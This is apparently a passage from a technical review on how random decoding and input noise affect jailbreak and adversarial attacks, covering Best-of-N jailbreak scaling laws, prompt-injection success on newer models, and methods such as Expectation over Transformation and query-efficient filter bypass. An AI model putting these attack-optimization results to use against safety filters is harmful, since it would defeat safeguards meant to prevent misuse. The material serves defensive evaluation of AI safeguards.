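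Later work found an even larger benefit from noise the attacker cannot predict. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built two versions of DiffPure, one that uses random noise only when it first alters the image and one that also uses it while cleaning the image up. Under a standard attack, the first kept 42% robust accuracy and the second 47%. Both lost most of that accuracy when the attacker knew all the noise, but the second held up fairly well when the attacker knew only the noise from the first stage. Liu and colleagues conclude that DiffPure resists attacks mainly because the attacker cannot find the most effective direction to change the image.

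This is evidence for keeping the noise secret, which is different from redrawing it for every request. An operator could in principle keep one secret draw for each input or account, so that an attacker would gain nothing by resending the same request.

Theoretical results are mixed. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a majority vote over enough fixed draws performs nearly as well as the randomized classifier it replaces. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes available to the attacker, so squaring the number of changes only doubles the draws. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one can outperform it. In the paper's experiment, a randomized classifier reached 55% accuracy under attack, compared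 with 42% for a classifier trained on adversarial examples.

The two sides are compatible because Pinot and colleagues measure accuracy on a single try. If every image had the same 55% chance of a correct label on each try, only 30% would be labeled correctly on both of two tries, which is already below the deterministic classifier's 42%.

### Attackers who change the input

The main reply to Lucas and colleagues is that few attackers would only resend the same input. A deterministic system can answer a reworded request differently, so an attacker who varies the request gets new chances there too.

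Zhang and colleagues discovered by accident how much a fresh random draw matters. In an early version of their tests, one attack used the same wording every time and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the attack's 100 tries per request were one try repeated, apart from small rounding differences. They reran everything at temperature 1 and now recommend counting the distinct answers as a routine check.

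*Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of Best-of-N attacks, counts augmentations separately from completions of each augmentation, the two sources of new chances for an attacker. On a frozen system, extra completions of the same wording don't help, but extra augmentations may, depending on how differently the system treats them. The table shows the chance of at least one success in 100 tries if each wording has a 1% chance of success.

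| What the attacker sends | Frozen system | Fresh draw per request |
|---|---|---|
| The same wording 100 times | 1% | 63% |
| 10 sets of 10 near-copies that always get the same result | 9.6% | 63% |
| 100 wordings with independent results | 63% | 63% |

Randomness makes the biggest difference when the attacker resends the exact same request, and it makes no difference in the last row. Even on a randomized system, the attacker has a reason to vary the wording, because the original wording might never succeed.

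The middle row matters because small changes to an image often don't affect whether the attack succeeds. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) counts several near-identical successful images as one success, since changing a few pixels of a successful image usually produces another. Near-copies of a failed image will often fail for the same reason.

Random changes to an input can defeat a deterministic classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that, for most CIFAR test images, adding random noise sometimes caused a mistake, even in models trained on noisy images.

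The last experiment by Lucas and colleagues also supports this point, although they designed it to show that deterministic defenses are easier to evaluate. They searched for adversarial examples near each image by varying it along one to six directions and testing every point on a grid. This works best when the model always gives the same output for the same point. For comparison, they also tested random points and ran projected gradient descent.

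k-Winners-Take-All is a deterministic defense that makes gradients hard to follow. Of the images on which at least one of the three methods succeeded against it, random points succeeded on 88% and a single run of gradient descent on 63%. An attacker who tried enough random changes could therefore beat this defense even though it had no randomness to exploit.

Voting does not solve this problem either. When Kassis and colleagues switched from altering individual pixels to making smoother changes across neighboring ones, DiffPure's accuracy under majority vote fell from 39% to 3%, even though the vote included 128 runs instead of ten.

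To keep the advantage of a frozen system, an operator would have to recognize different versions of a request as the same one. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple form of this by standardizing capitalization, spacing and equivalent characters before passing the text to the model. None of the Best-of-N variants became identical, because that attack also scrambles letters and adds typing noise.

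## Random decoding under Best-of-N attacks

In a Best-of-N attack, the model's responses vary because of both the attacker's augmentations and the model's token sampling. An operator can't stop the augmentations but can remove almost all of the randomness in sampling by setting the temperature to 0. Whether that helps depends on how much of the attack's success comes from sampling.

### The attack on the models of 2024

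Hughes and colleagues took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and sent up to 10,000 augmented versions of each at temperature 1. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers checked every flagged answer by hand. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave any relevant information, even if incomplete.

| Model | ASR, 100 tries | ASR, 1,000 tries | ASR, 10,000 tries |
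|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A single try with the original wording worked for only one of the 159 requests (0.6%) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues repeated the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the version they published at NeurIPS in 2025, and reported that the attack also works on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. All of these models are now old, but the results are still useful because the researchers also measured how much sampling and augmentation each contribute, which few later studies have done.

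### Resending the original wording

To isolate the effect of sampling, Hughes and colleagues sent each request 500 times at temperature 1 without changing it. The attack success rate was roughly 7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro (23% after 500 tries with augmentations), 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%) and 19% on GPT-4o (66%). The figures for plain resending are estimates from ratios in the paper, whose text seems to swap the names of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, resending barely raised the success rate on any text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

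Sampling alone succeeds more often against small open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues sent each of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B 100 times at temperature 1 and got a harmful answer to 52 of them. Paraphrasing the request for each try raised the count to 69, and the character changes of the Best-of-N attack raised it to 89.

In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2-7B gave no harmful answers in a single try at each of 50 unchanged requests. After 100 tries per request at temperature 0.8, it had given harmful answers to half of them. A 0.7% chance of success per try would explain both results if the chance were the same for every request. The model ran with a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.9, so cutting off unlikely tokens did not prevent these answers. The 50% figure is based on a language model's judgments. A cruder check, which counted any answer without typical refusal phrases as a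 success, gave 100%, even though some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

### The full attack at temperature 0

Hughes and colleagues also repeated the full attack, with augmentations and up to 10,000 tries, at temperature 0. Among text models, the ASR fell least on Claude 3 Opus, by 0.7 percentage points, and most on Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 27.7 points, more than half of its original 50%. The pattern was similar for requests sent as images, but the ASR fell more for spoken requests. The researchers suspect that audio services filter the sound before it reaches the model, which would weaken the augmentations and make sampling more important.

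Temperature 0 therefore stops an attacker who only resends, but on most of these models it barely slows one who varies the wording.

Random decoding can help the attacker much more if the defense itself relies on sampling. Zhang and colleagues disguised each of 100 requests once and sent the same wording 100 times, first at temperature 1 and then at 0. They compared undefended models with two kinds of defense. SAGE has the model make the safety decision and answer in a single response, while SelfDefend first has a separate model judge the request, always at temperature 0. The table shows how many requests got at least one harmful answer at each temperature.

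| Model | No defense, T = 1 → 0 | SAGE, T = 1 → 0 | SelfDefend, T = 1 → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Without sampling, SAGE failed on only 0 to 16 requests. Its relative improvement was clearly larger than SelfDefend's on the three smaller models, but the difference was within the margin of error on the largest. This test favors temperature 0 because the attacker never changed the prompt, so sampling was almost the only source of variation between attempts.

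The undefended models still answered most requests at temperature 0, presumably because the disguise often made a harmful answer the most likely one. In another round of the experiment, about half of the individual tries on the three smaller models succeeded at temperature 1. An attacker with a single try would therefore probably have done better at temperature 0.

### Successful prompts often fail the next time

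Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded once at temperature 1 and sent each another 100 times. The table shows the average share of harmful answers.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

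The averages over all models are 29% and 33%. Elsewhere the paper gives 20%, 30% and 32% for temperature 1 and 47% for temperature 0, but these figures do not match its per-model results.

The average success rates at the two temperatures are close, but the successes are spread differently across prompts. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never. So for about a third of the prompts, a harmful answer was the model's most likely one, while the others had relied on random sampling to produce one.

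Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds "by exploiting system randomness rather than discovering reliable harmful patterns". That is too strong. In their own tests at temperature 0, the attack still worked with very little randomness in the system, so it must have found many prompts that succeed reliably. An operator who turns sampling off therefore makes successful prompts somewhat harder to find, but also lets attackers reuse and share them almost without fail.

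### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues found that the ASR of most models follows a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants for each model, and log is the natural logarithm. The formula fits the GPT-4o results closely. An ASR of 49.4% after 100 tries gives −log(ASR) = 0.705, and 74.4% after 1,000 tries gives 0.296, which is 0.42 times as large. Another tenfold increase in tries should multiply the value by 0.42 again, giving 0.124 after 10,000 tries, or an ASR of 88.3%. The measured ASR was 88.7%.

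Forecasts for text models from 1,000 to 10,000 tries were off by 4.4 points on average. They tended to be too low for models with a high attack success rate, partly because the method treated every request that had not yet succeeded as impossible.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the power law by differences between requests. A request with a small success probability p survives N tries with a probability of about e^(−pN). Now suppose that, for small p, the density of requests with that probability is C × p^(α−1), where C and α are constants. Averaged over all requests, the chance of surviving N tries is then about

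∫ C p^(α−1) e^(−pN) dp = C × Γ(α) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share of failures, so both fall at the same rate.

The Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use has this shape near zero. For large N it gives

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)) × N^(−α)

In the earlier example, with α = 0.4 and β = 39.6, the share of requests that have not succeeded falls from 27% after 1,000 tries to 11% after 10,000. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

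Much of a request's difficulty seems to come from the request rather than the model. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many tries each one took and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. Repeated runs on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds correlated at only 0.78 and 0.86, so different models agreed almost as well as repeated runs of one model. Correlations with the other models were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, for a version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The number of tries was much less predictable than the ranking and often varied by several orders of magnitude for the same request.

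A defense can lower the whole ASR curve without changing how much the attacker gains from each tenfold increase in tries, or it can reduce that gain by making the curve rise more slowly. A reply under the LessWrong post by Hughes and colleagues suggests that circuit breaking changes the curve's exponent somewhat, but that training a model on examples of many-shot jailbreaking, a different attack, did not.

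### Does the exponent stay constant?

Two papers from 2026 question whether a single power law holds at every scale. According to Marco Biroli's *Escaping Alignment*, the Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, by Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, reports that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli proposes instead that the power law's exponent rises gradually and that the exponential phase comes from using too few test requests.

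In any finite test set, one request is the hardest to break. Once the attacker has made enough tries to break the others, the average survival rate depends almost entirely on that request. A single request's chance of surviving falls exponentially with more tries, so the average then does too. In Biroli's tests on Qwen2.5-3B with 400 requests, this exponential decline began after about 100 tries with a lenient judge. With a stricter judge, it would begin after about 20,000 tries, based on the fitted model.

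Biroli also measured the exponent directly on Qwen2.5-7B, in a range where no single request dominated. The exponent here describes how fast the share of failures falls, as scored by the stricter judge.

| Tries | Measured exponent | Biroli's model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Hughes and colleagues' power law, fitted to the first 100 tries, stays between 0.13 and 0.28. When Biroli used such fits to predict the share of failures for up to 10,000 tries, the new model was typically off by a factor of 1.2 or less. The Beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.3 to 2, and the power law by 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge.

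The drift is much harder to see in the 2024 data. On GPT-4o, the exponent b is 0.38 between 100 and 1,000 tries and 0.39 between 1,000 and 10,000. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is 0.28 and then 0.27. The power law is good enough for those models up to 10,000 tries. The dispute matters more to someone who measures 100 tries and wants to estimate what an attacker could do with far more.

### Separating augmentations from completions

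In Biroli's model, the attacker sends N augmentations of a request and gets M completions of each. By analogy with particles that need heat to cross a barrier, one completion is harmful with probability

p = e^(−α − η/T)

Each request has its own value of α, which does not depend on the temperature T. Each augmentation has its own value of η, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1 ÷ β. The model caps p at 1. The symbols α and β here are unrelated to those of the Beta distribution above.

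All M completions of one augmentation fail with probability (1 − p)^M. For a single request, the chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (average of (1 − p)^M over augmentations)^N

Averaging p over fresh augmentations gives a simple formula for the success probability of a single try:

e^(−α) × βT ÷ (1 + βT)

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the central values are α = 2.14 and log β = −2.09, so β is about 0.124. The next table applies the model to a request with these values and an attacker with 100 tries.

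| How the attacker spends 100 tries | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 augmentations, 1 completion each | 73% | 50% |
| 10 augmentations, 10 completions each | 65% | 42% |
| 1 random augmentation, 100 completions | 31% | 17% |

Trying a new augmentation is always at least as good as sampling another completion from the same one if both use the same resources. Sampling several completions per augmentation can still be worthwhile if the extra completions use fewer resources, for instance because the attacker runs the model locally and has to process each prompt only once.

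Under this model, a prompt that has worked once is worth trying again because it is likely to have a low η. In this example, such a prompt works again 6% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% for a random augmentation.

### What halving the temperature does

Suppose an attacker has one particular prompt that succeeds 1% of the time at temperature 1. The model gives its success probability at another temperature T as

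p(T) = e^(−α(1 − 1/T)) × p(1)^(1/T)

At temperature 0.5 this is e^2.14 × 0.01², or about 0.085%. The attacker now needs 1,177 tries on average instead of 100.

An attacker who uses a fresh augmentation for each try loses much less:

| Augmentation | η | Success at T = 1 | Success at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| The prompt in the example | 2.47 | 1% | 0.085% |
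| Median | 5.60 | 0.043% | 0.00016% |
| Average over all augmentations | – | 1.3% | 0.69% |

The median augmentation becomes about 270 times less likely to succeed, but the average success probability falls by only about half, so the expected number of tries rises from 77 to 146. Most of the average comes from a few augmentations with a low η, which the temperature hardly affects.

In this model, halving the temperature reduces the average by at most half, for any α and β. The reduction is smaller when β is large. With the central values for Gemma-2-9B, it is only 22%, compared with 47% for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A better prompt can have a much larger effect. When Hughes and colleagues put many examples of harmful answers before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack needed about 28 times fewer tries to reach the same ASR.

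The evidence for the temperature formula is limited. Biroli tested it on one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, at four temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. In that test, its errors were 4 to 7 times smaller than those of a version in which α also depended on temperature. The figures for the 7B model are predictions. Most of the experiments augmented the text by adding noise to the model's numerical representation of it, which requires access to the weights, but a test with character changes on Qwen2.5-3B also fitted the general model.

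Another weakness is that the central values come from a lenient judge. In a hand check of 500 answers from the 3B model, only 14% of the answers flagged by this judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the stricter judge. The absolute success rates in the example are therefore probably too high.

The formula also can't hold all the way down to temperature 0. It gives 0.14% at a temperature of 0.1 and approaches zero below that, which implies that Best-of-N attacks should fail at temperature 0. Hughes and colleagues found that the attacks still work there on every text model they tested. The formula leaves out prompts whose most likely answer is harmful, and lowering the temperature makes that answer even more likely.

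### Changing only the decoding settings

An attacker who can choose the decoding settings can also get different answers by changing them. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing these settings alone could weaken the safeguards of open models. Hughes and colleagues compare this method to their own repeated sampling.

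Temperature may hardly matter for attacks that get only one try. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) studied language models that screen code for security flaws. They prepared short strings on another model and inserted them into flawed code in places such as comments or variable names, where they were meant to leave its behavior unchanged. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of five such edits made GPT-4o call the code harmless. Attacks succeeded for 87.0% of the flaws that GPT-4o had originally detected at temperature 0, and for 85.2% on average over three runs at temperature 0.7.

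The overall difference is small, but some attacks became more successful and others less. At the higher temperature, the success rate fell from 31% to 28% for attacks using renamed variables and rose from 72% to 74% for those using text in an inactive block of code. Sun and colleagues conclude that the weakness does not depend on sampling. However, their test provides little evidence about a persistent attacker, because they averaged the three runs at temperature 0.7 instead of counting an attack as successful if any run succeeded.

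### Repeated tries on newer models

Recent figures for repeated attempts mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, ten would succeed 38% of the time and 100 more than 99%. The slower rise suggests that the chance of success varies between attempts here too.

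The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on the model, shows that the success of repeated attacks depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards.

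Newer models do better on at least some of these tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the lowest attack success rate yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. None of these tests separates the effect of the model's sampling from the effect of changing the attack, so they measure how well repeated attempts work but not how much randomness contributes.

Fixed disguises also seem to have become much less effective for jailbreaks. AI4I (2026) made about 50,000 attempts on each of three Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using encodings, ciphers, role-play and similar templates. The confirmed success rate was at most 0.2%. Almost all confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another language model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, and these usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites.

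## How noise affects attackers who learn from each query

Fresh random draws help an attacker who resends the same prompt, but they hinder one who improves a prompt step by step and has to tell whether each change helped. A better version can do worse by chance, so the attacker may have to test each version many times, whereas one test would be enough without randomness.

### The cost of a comparison

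Suppose one version of a prompt succeeds in 1% of tries and another in 2%, and the attacker sees only whether each try succeeded. A standard formula gives the number of tries per version needed to tell them apart:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Setting z₁ = 1.645 gives the attacker a 5% chance of accepting a change that makes no difference, and setting z₂ = 0.842 gives them an 80% chance of noticing the real improvement. With these values, the attacker needs about 1,800 tries per version, while the better version would succeed by luck after 50 tries on average.

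| Success rate of the two versions | Tries per version to tell them apart | Average tries until the better one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1.1% | 128,000 | 91 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 6,100 | 67 |
| 1% and 2% | 1,800 | 50 |
| 1% and 5% | 220 | 20 |

By the end of the comparison between 1% and 2%, the attacker would already have about 55 harmful answers. For any small success probability p, confirming that a change has doubled it takes about 37 ÷ p tries across both versions, while getting one harmful answer by resending the first version takes 1 ÷ p tries on average. An attacker who needs only one answer is therefore better off resending a prompt that has any reasonable chance of working. Improving the prompt makes sense if it almost never works, or if the attacker wants one that works reliably or for many requests.

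Attackers don't need scientific certainty, so they can use fewer than 1,800 tries per version. One who accepts a 25% chance of keeping a useless change and a 40% chance of missing a good one needs only about 250.

Many attackers see more than success or failure, such as a score for each answer. If the scores vary randomly with standard deviation σ and a change improves the average by δ, an attacker needs about 12.4 × (σ ÷ δ)² tries per version to detect the improvement. That is about 12 tries when the noise is as large as the improvement and 1,240 when it is ten times as large. Noise therefore most hinders attackers who make many small improvements.

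The effect of a randomized system prompt also depends on how often the operator redraws it. If each account keeps one prompt, the attacker can test two versions of an attack under the same prompt, and much of the prompt's effect cancels out in the comparison. Redrawing the prompt for every request prevents this and hinders comparison the most, but it also gives the most new chances to an attacker who resends the same attack.

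### Averaging over the defense's randomness

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate its gradient, which describes how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. If a defense randomly alters the image before classifying it, each calculation gives a different gradient, and a change to the image that helps the attacker under one alteration may not help under the next.

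Expectation over Transformation (EOT) solves this by looking for an image that fools the classifier on average over all draws. If f is the classifier's output, x the image and t the random alteration, then

gradient of average f(t(x)) = average of the gradients of f(t(x))

The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient for several random draws, average the results and take a step in that direction.

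Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT to break several randomized defenses. They call gradients obfuscated when a defense makes them useless to an attacker without making the classifier more robust. A defense can do this with randomness, with operations that have no useful gradient, or with chains of calculations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of the nine defenses they examined from a leading 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

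One of these defenses randomly resized each image and added a border of random width. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over more random choices "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, so the result did not depend on lucky random choices. Averaging ten gradients per step defeated another defense, which randomly switched off parts of the network.

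Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust. That is reasonable when attackers have their own copy of the model. On a hosted service, where each query costs money and risks detection, needing ten times as many queries could stop some attackers.

### Too little randomness, or too much

Many randomized defenses were so weak that attackers did not need EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated earlier attacks on five defenses with only one gradient per step and still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. For the resizing defense, 200 gradient calculations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack. An attack that takes many small steps already averages out some of the noise.

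EOT did help against stronger noise. With 1,000 gradient calculations, an attack on a classifier with heavy random noise succeeded 40.3% of the time when it averaged ten gradients per step and 34.8% when it used one.

Strong noise also causes mistakes on ordinary images, so operators usually train the classifier on noisy images until the noise no longer affects its answers. Gao and colleagues call this invariance and point out that it undermines the defense. If the noise never changed an answer, the classifier would behave as if there were no noise, even under attack.

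They illustrate this with a model with two equally common classes. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 or +1 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier uses only its sign. The defense adds random noise with mean 1, and the attacker can shift each input by a fixed amount. The table gives the results of their formulas for noise with standard deviation 1 and a shift of 0.5.

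| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not adjusted | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, adjusted to it | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many noisy copies | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The noisy classifiers get fewer inputs right under attack than the one without noise. Noise seems to help in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, until the classifier adapts to it. In this example, that apparent gain comes entirely from mistakes the noise causes before the attack begins.

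Their experiments on real images show the same conflict. They tested BaRT, a defense that combines several random image changes, with up to six changes at once. Training the classifier on the altered images raised its accuracy above 90% but also brought the attack's success rate close to 100%.

These results concern attackers who know the model and the range of random choices. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise makes attacks harder for an attacker with few queries and limited knowledge of the defense.

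### Small noise against attackers with only queries

Attackers on a hosted classifier have to estimate gradients by sending slightly different images and comparing the answers. Even a little noise can hide the small differences between those answers.

The best evidence that randomness makes attacks harder comes from Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*. They used one line of code to add new random noise to every image before passing it to a standard classifier. The noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They ran six attacks on 250 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Three of the attacks used the probability of each label, and the other three used only the chosen label.

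| Noise | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average attack success after 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 87.9% |
| 0.001 | 76.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 10.0% |

This is a large benefit for a loss of less than one point of accuracy, but those attacks were designed for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image. Byun and colleagues therefore also tested an adaptive attacker who sends each image several times and uses the most common label. They ran this test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, with an attack that succeeded 89.2% of the time after 10,000 queries without noise.

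| Total queries | Each image sent once | Each image sent several times |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 times) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 times) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 times) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 times) |

Byun and colleagues conclude that repetition is ineffective because the number of queries is limited. That is true up to about 50,000 queries, but repetition clearly helps beyond that. The noise still provided considerable protection, since the attacker reached only about half the original success rate with 20 times as many queries.

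Noise alone was much less effective against an attack that used gradients from other classifiers to choose promising directions. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 42.4% only when Byun and colleagues also trained the classifier on adversarial examples.

### Larger steps and better statistics

Attackers can also respond to noise by making larger changes between queries, so that the differences stand out. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the ratio of the defender's noise, ν, to the size of the attacker's test changes, μ, largely determines how well the defense works. In their analysis, an upper limit on the number of queries the attack needs grows in proportion to

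(ν ÷ μ + 0.71)²

Noise twice as large as the attacker's changes raises this upper limit on queries about 15-fold compared with no noise, though an attacker may need fewer. Larger changes reduce the relative size of the noise but make the estimated gradient less accurate. When Qin and colleagues increased the size of the changes, μ, from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rate of one attack rose from 5.1% to 22.8%.

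They tested seven attacks with up to 10,000 queries, choosing the best step size and number of repetitions for each. Noise of 0.02 reduced the average success rate on ImageNet from 92% to 62%. This protection was much weaker than in the main test by Byun and colleagues, although the noise was twice as large. Some of the gap may come from differences in the attacks and in how much they could change an image, but adapting the attacks to the noise probably explains much of it. The success rate of Square, the most efficient attack at the time, fell only from 100% to 90%, and its successful attacks needed an average of 82 queries instead of 77.

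Repeating queries did not help every attack when the total number of queries was fixed. In a separate ImageNet test, sending each query ten times reduced Square's failure rate from 35% to 17%. But the failure rate of NES, an attack that estimates gradients, rose from 76% to 78% because the repetitions left it with fewer steps.

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts an earlier attack, HopSkipJump, to noise more thoroughly. HopSkipJump uses only the model's output label to search for the boundary where that label changes, so one wrong answer can send the search in the wrong direction. The adapted version estimates how noisy the answers are near the boundary, repeats queries only as often as necessary, and tests points farther apart. The table shows how much each attack had to change a handwritten digit to get a wrong label, so smaller numbers are better for the attacker.

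| Random wrong labels | Original attack | Original with three votes per query | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

At 5% wrong labels, the adapted attack used only about a third more queries than the original. If an answer is wrong with probability ε and the boundary is otherwise sharp, their formula for estimating a gradient implies that noise multiplies the number of queries by

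1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)²

The number of queries an attacker needs grows by a factor of about 1.2 when 5% of answers are wrong, 4 when 25% are wrong and 100 when 45% are wrong. An attacker therefore needs few extra queries to overcome occasional errors, but very many when the answers are almost random.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested defenses that add noise, crop inputs randomly or randomly switch off parts of the network. They conclude that such defenses offer "almost no extra robustness", because the adapted attack eventually found changes as small as those that fool the undefended classifier. However, with strong noise the attack could need a million queries, so the defenses could make the classifier's weaknesses much harder to find even though they did not remove them.

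In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) added noise inside the network instead of to the image. They report better resistance both to attacks that see probabilities and to attacks that see only labels, with little loss of accuracy.

### What attackers on language models can observe

The effect of noise on an adversarial search against a language model depends on what the attacker sees. Some services have returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. An attacker can use them to tell whether a change to the prompt made a cooperative first word more likely, even if the model still refuses. Token sampling adds no noise to these probabilities, because the model computes them before the system draws a token.

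Small rounding differences can still add noise to the probabilities that guide an attacker's search. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed and got varying probabilities. They write that this made their search less effective. Even so, the search raised the attack success rate on 50 requests from 28% to 96%, with help from results it had found for easier requests. Withholding the probabilities did more to prevent the search than the noise did. Claude models did not return them, so Andriushchenko and colleagues had to use other methods on those models.

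Other attackers use a judge model to score each answer, so they face noise in both the answer and the score. If scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 2 points, an attacker needs about 50 answers to each version of a prompt to reliably detect an improvement of one point. The judge can also make consistent errors, which repetition does not fix. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that a search can exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting harmful answers, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

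An attacker can also use the wording of a refusal to work out what to change, which isn't possible with a single number. Noise can do little to slow such a search if one or two rewrites are enough, as they usually were in AI4I's successful attacks on Claude models.

Attackers get the least information when they see only whether a filter blocked each request, but that can be enough to get past it. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, used this feedback to get past the filters for biological misuse on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, with 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively. Their method assumes that a filter always gives the same verdict on the same input, and they did not test highly random filters. If an adapted version could handle noise as efficiently as the attack on image classifiers, a filter that gave the wrong verdict 5% of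 the time would increase the number of queries by only about a quarter. The wrong verdicts would also block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. Davies and colleagues instead recommend monitoring many requests together, because the attack triggers the filter so often. They used accounts exempt from bans, which ordinary attackers don't have.

### Adaptive attacks on published defenses

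Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses for language models. Some added protective instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some filtered inputs or outputs, and some relied on a secret. The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search or human attackers, including more than 500 participants in an online competition. In their original evaluations, most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

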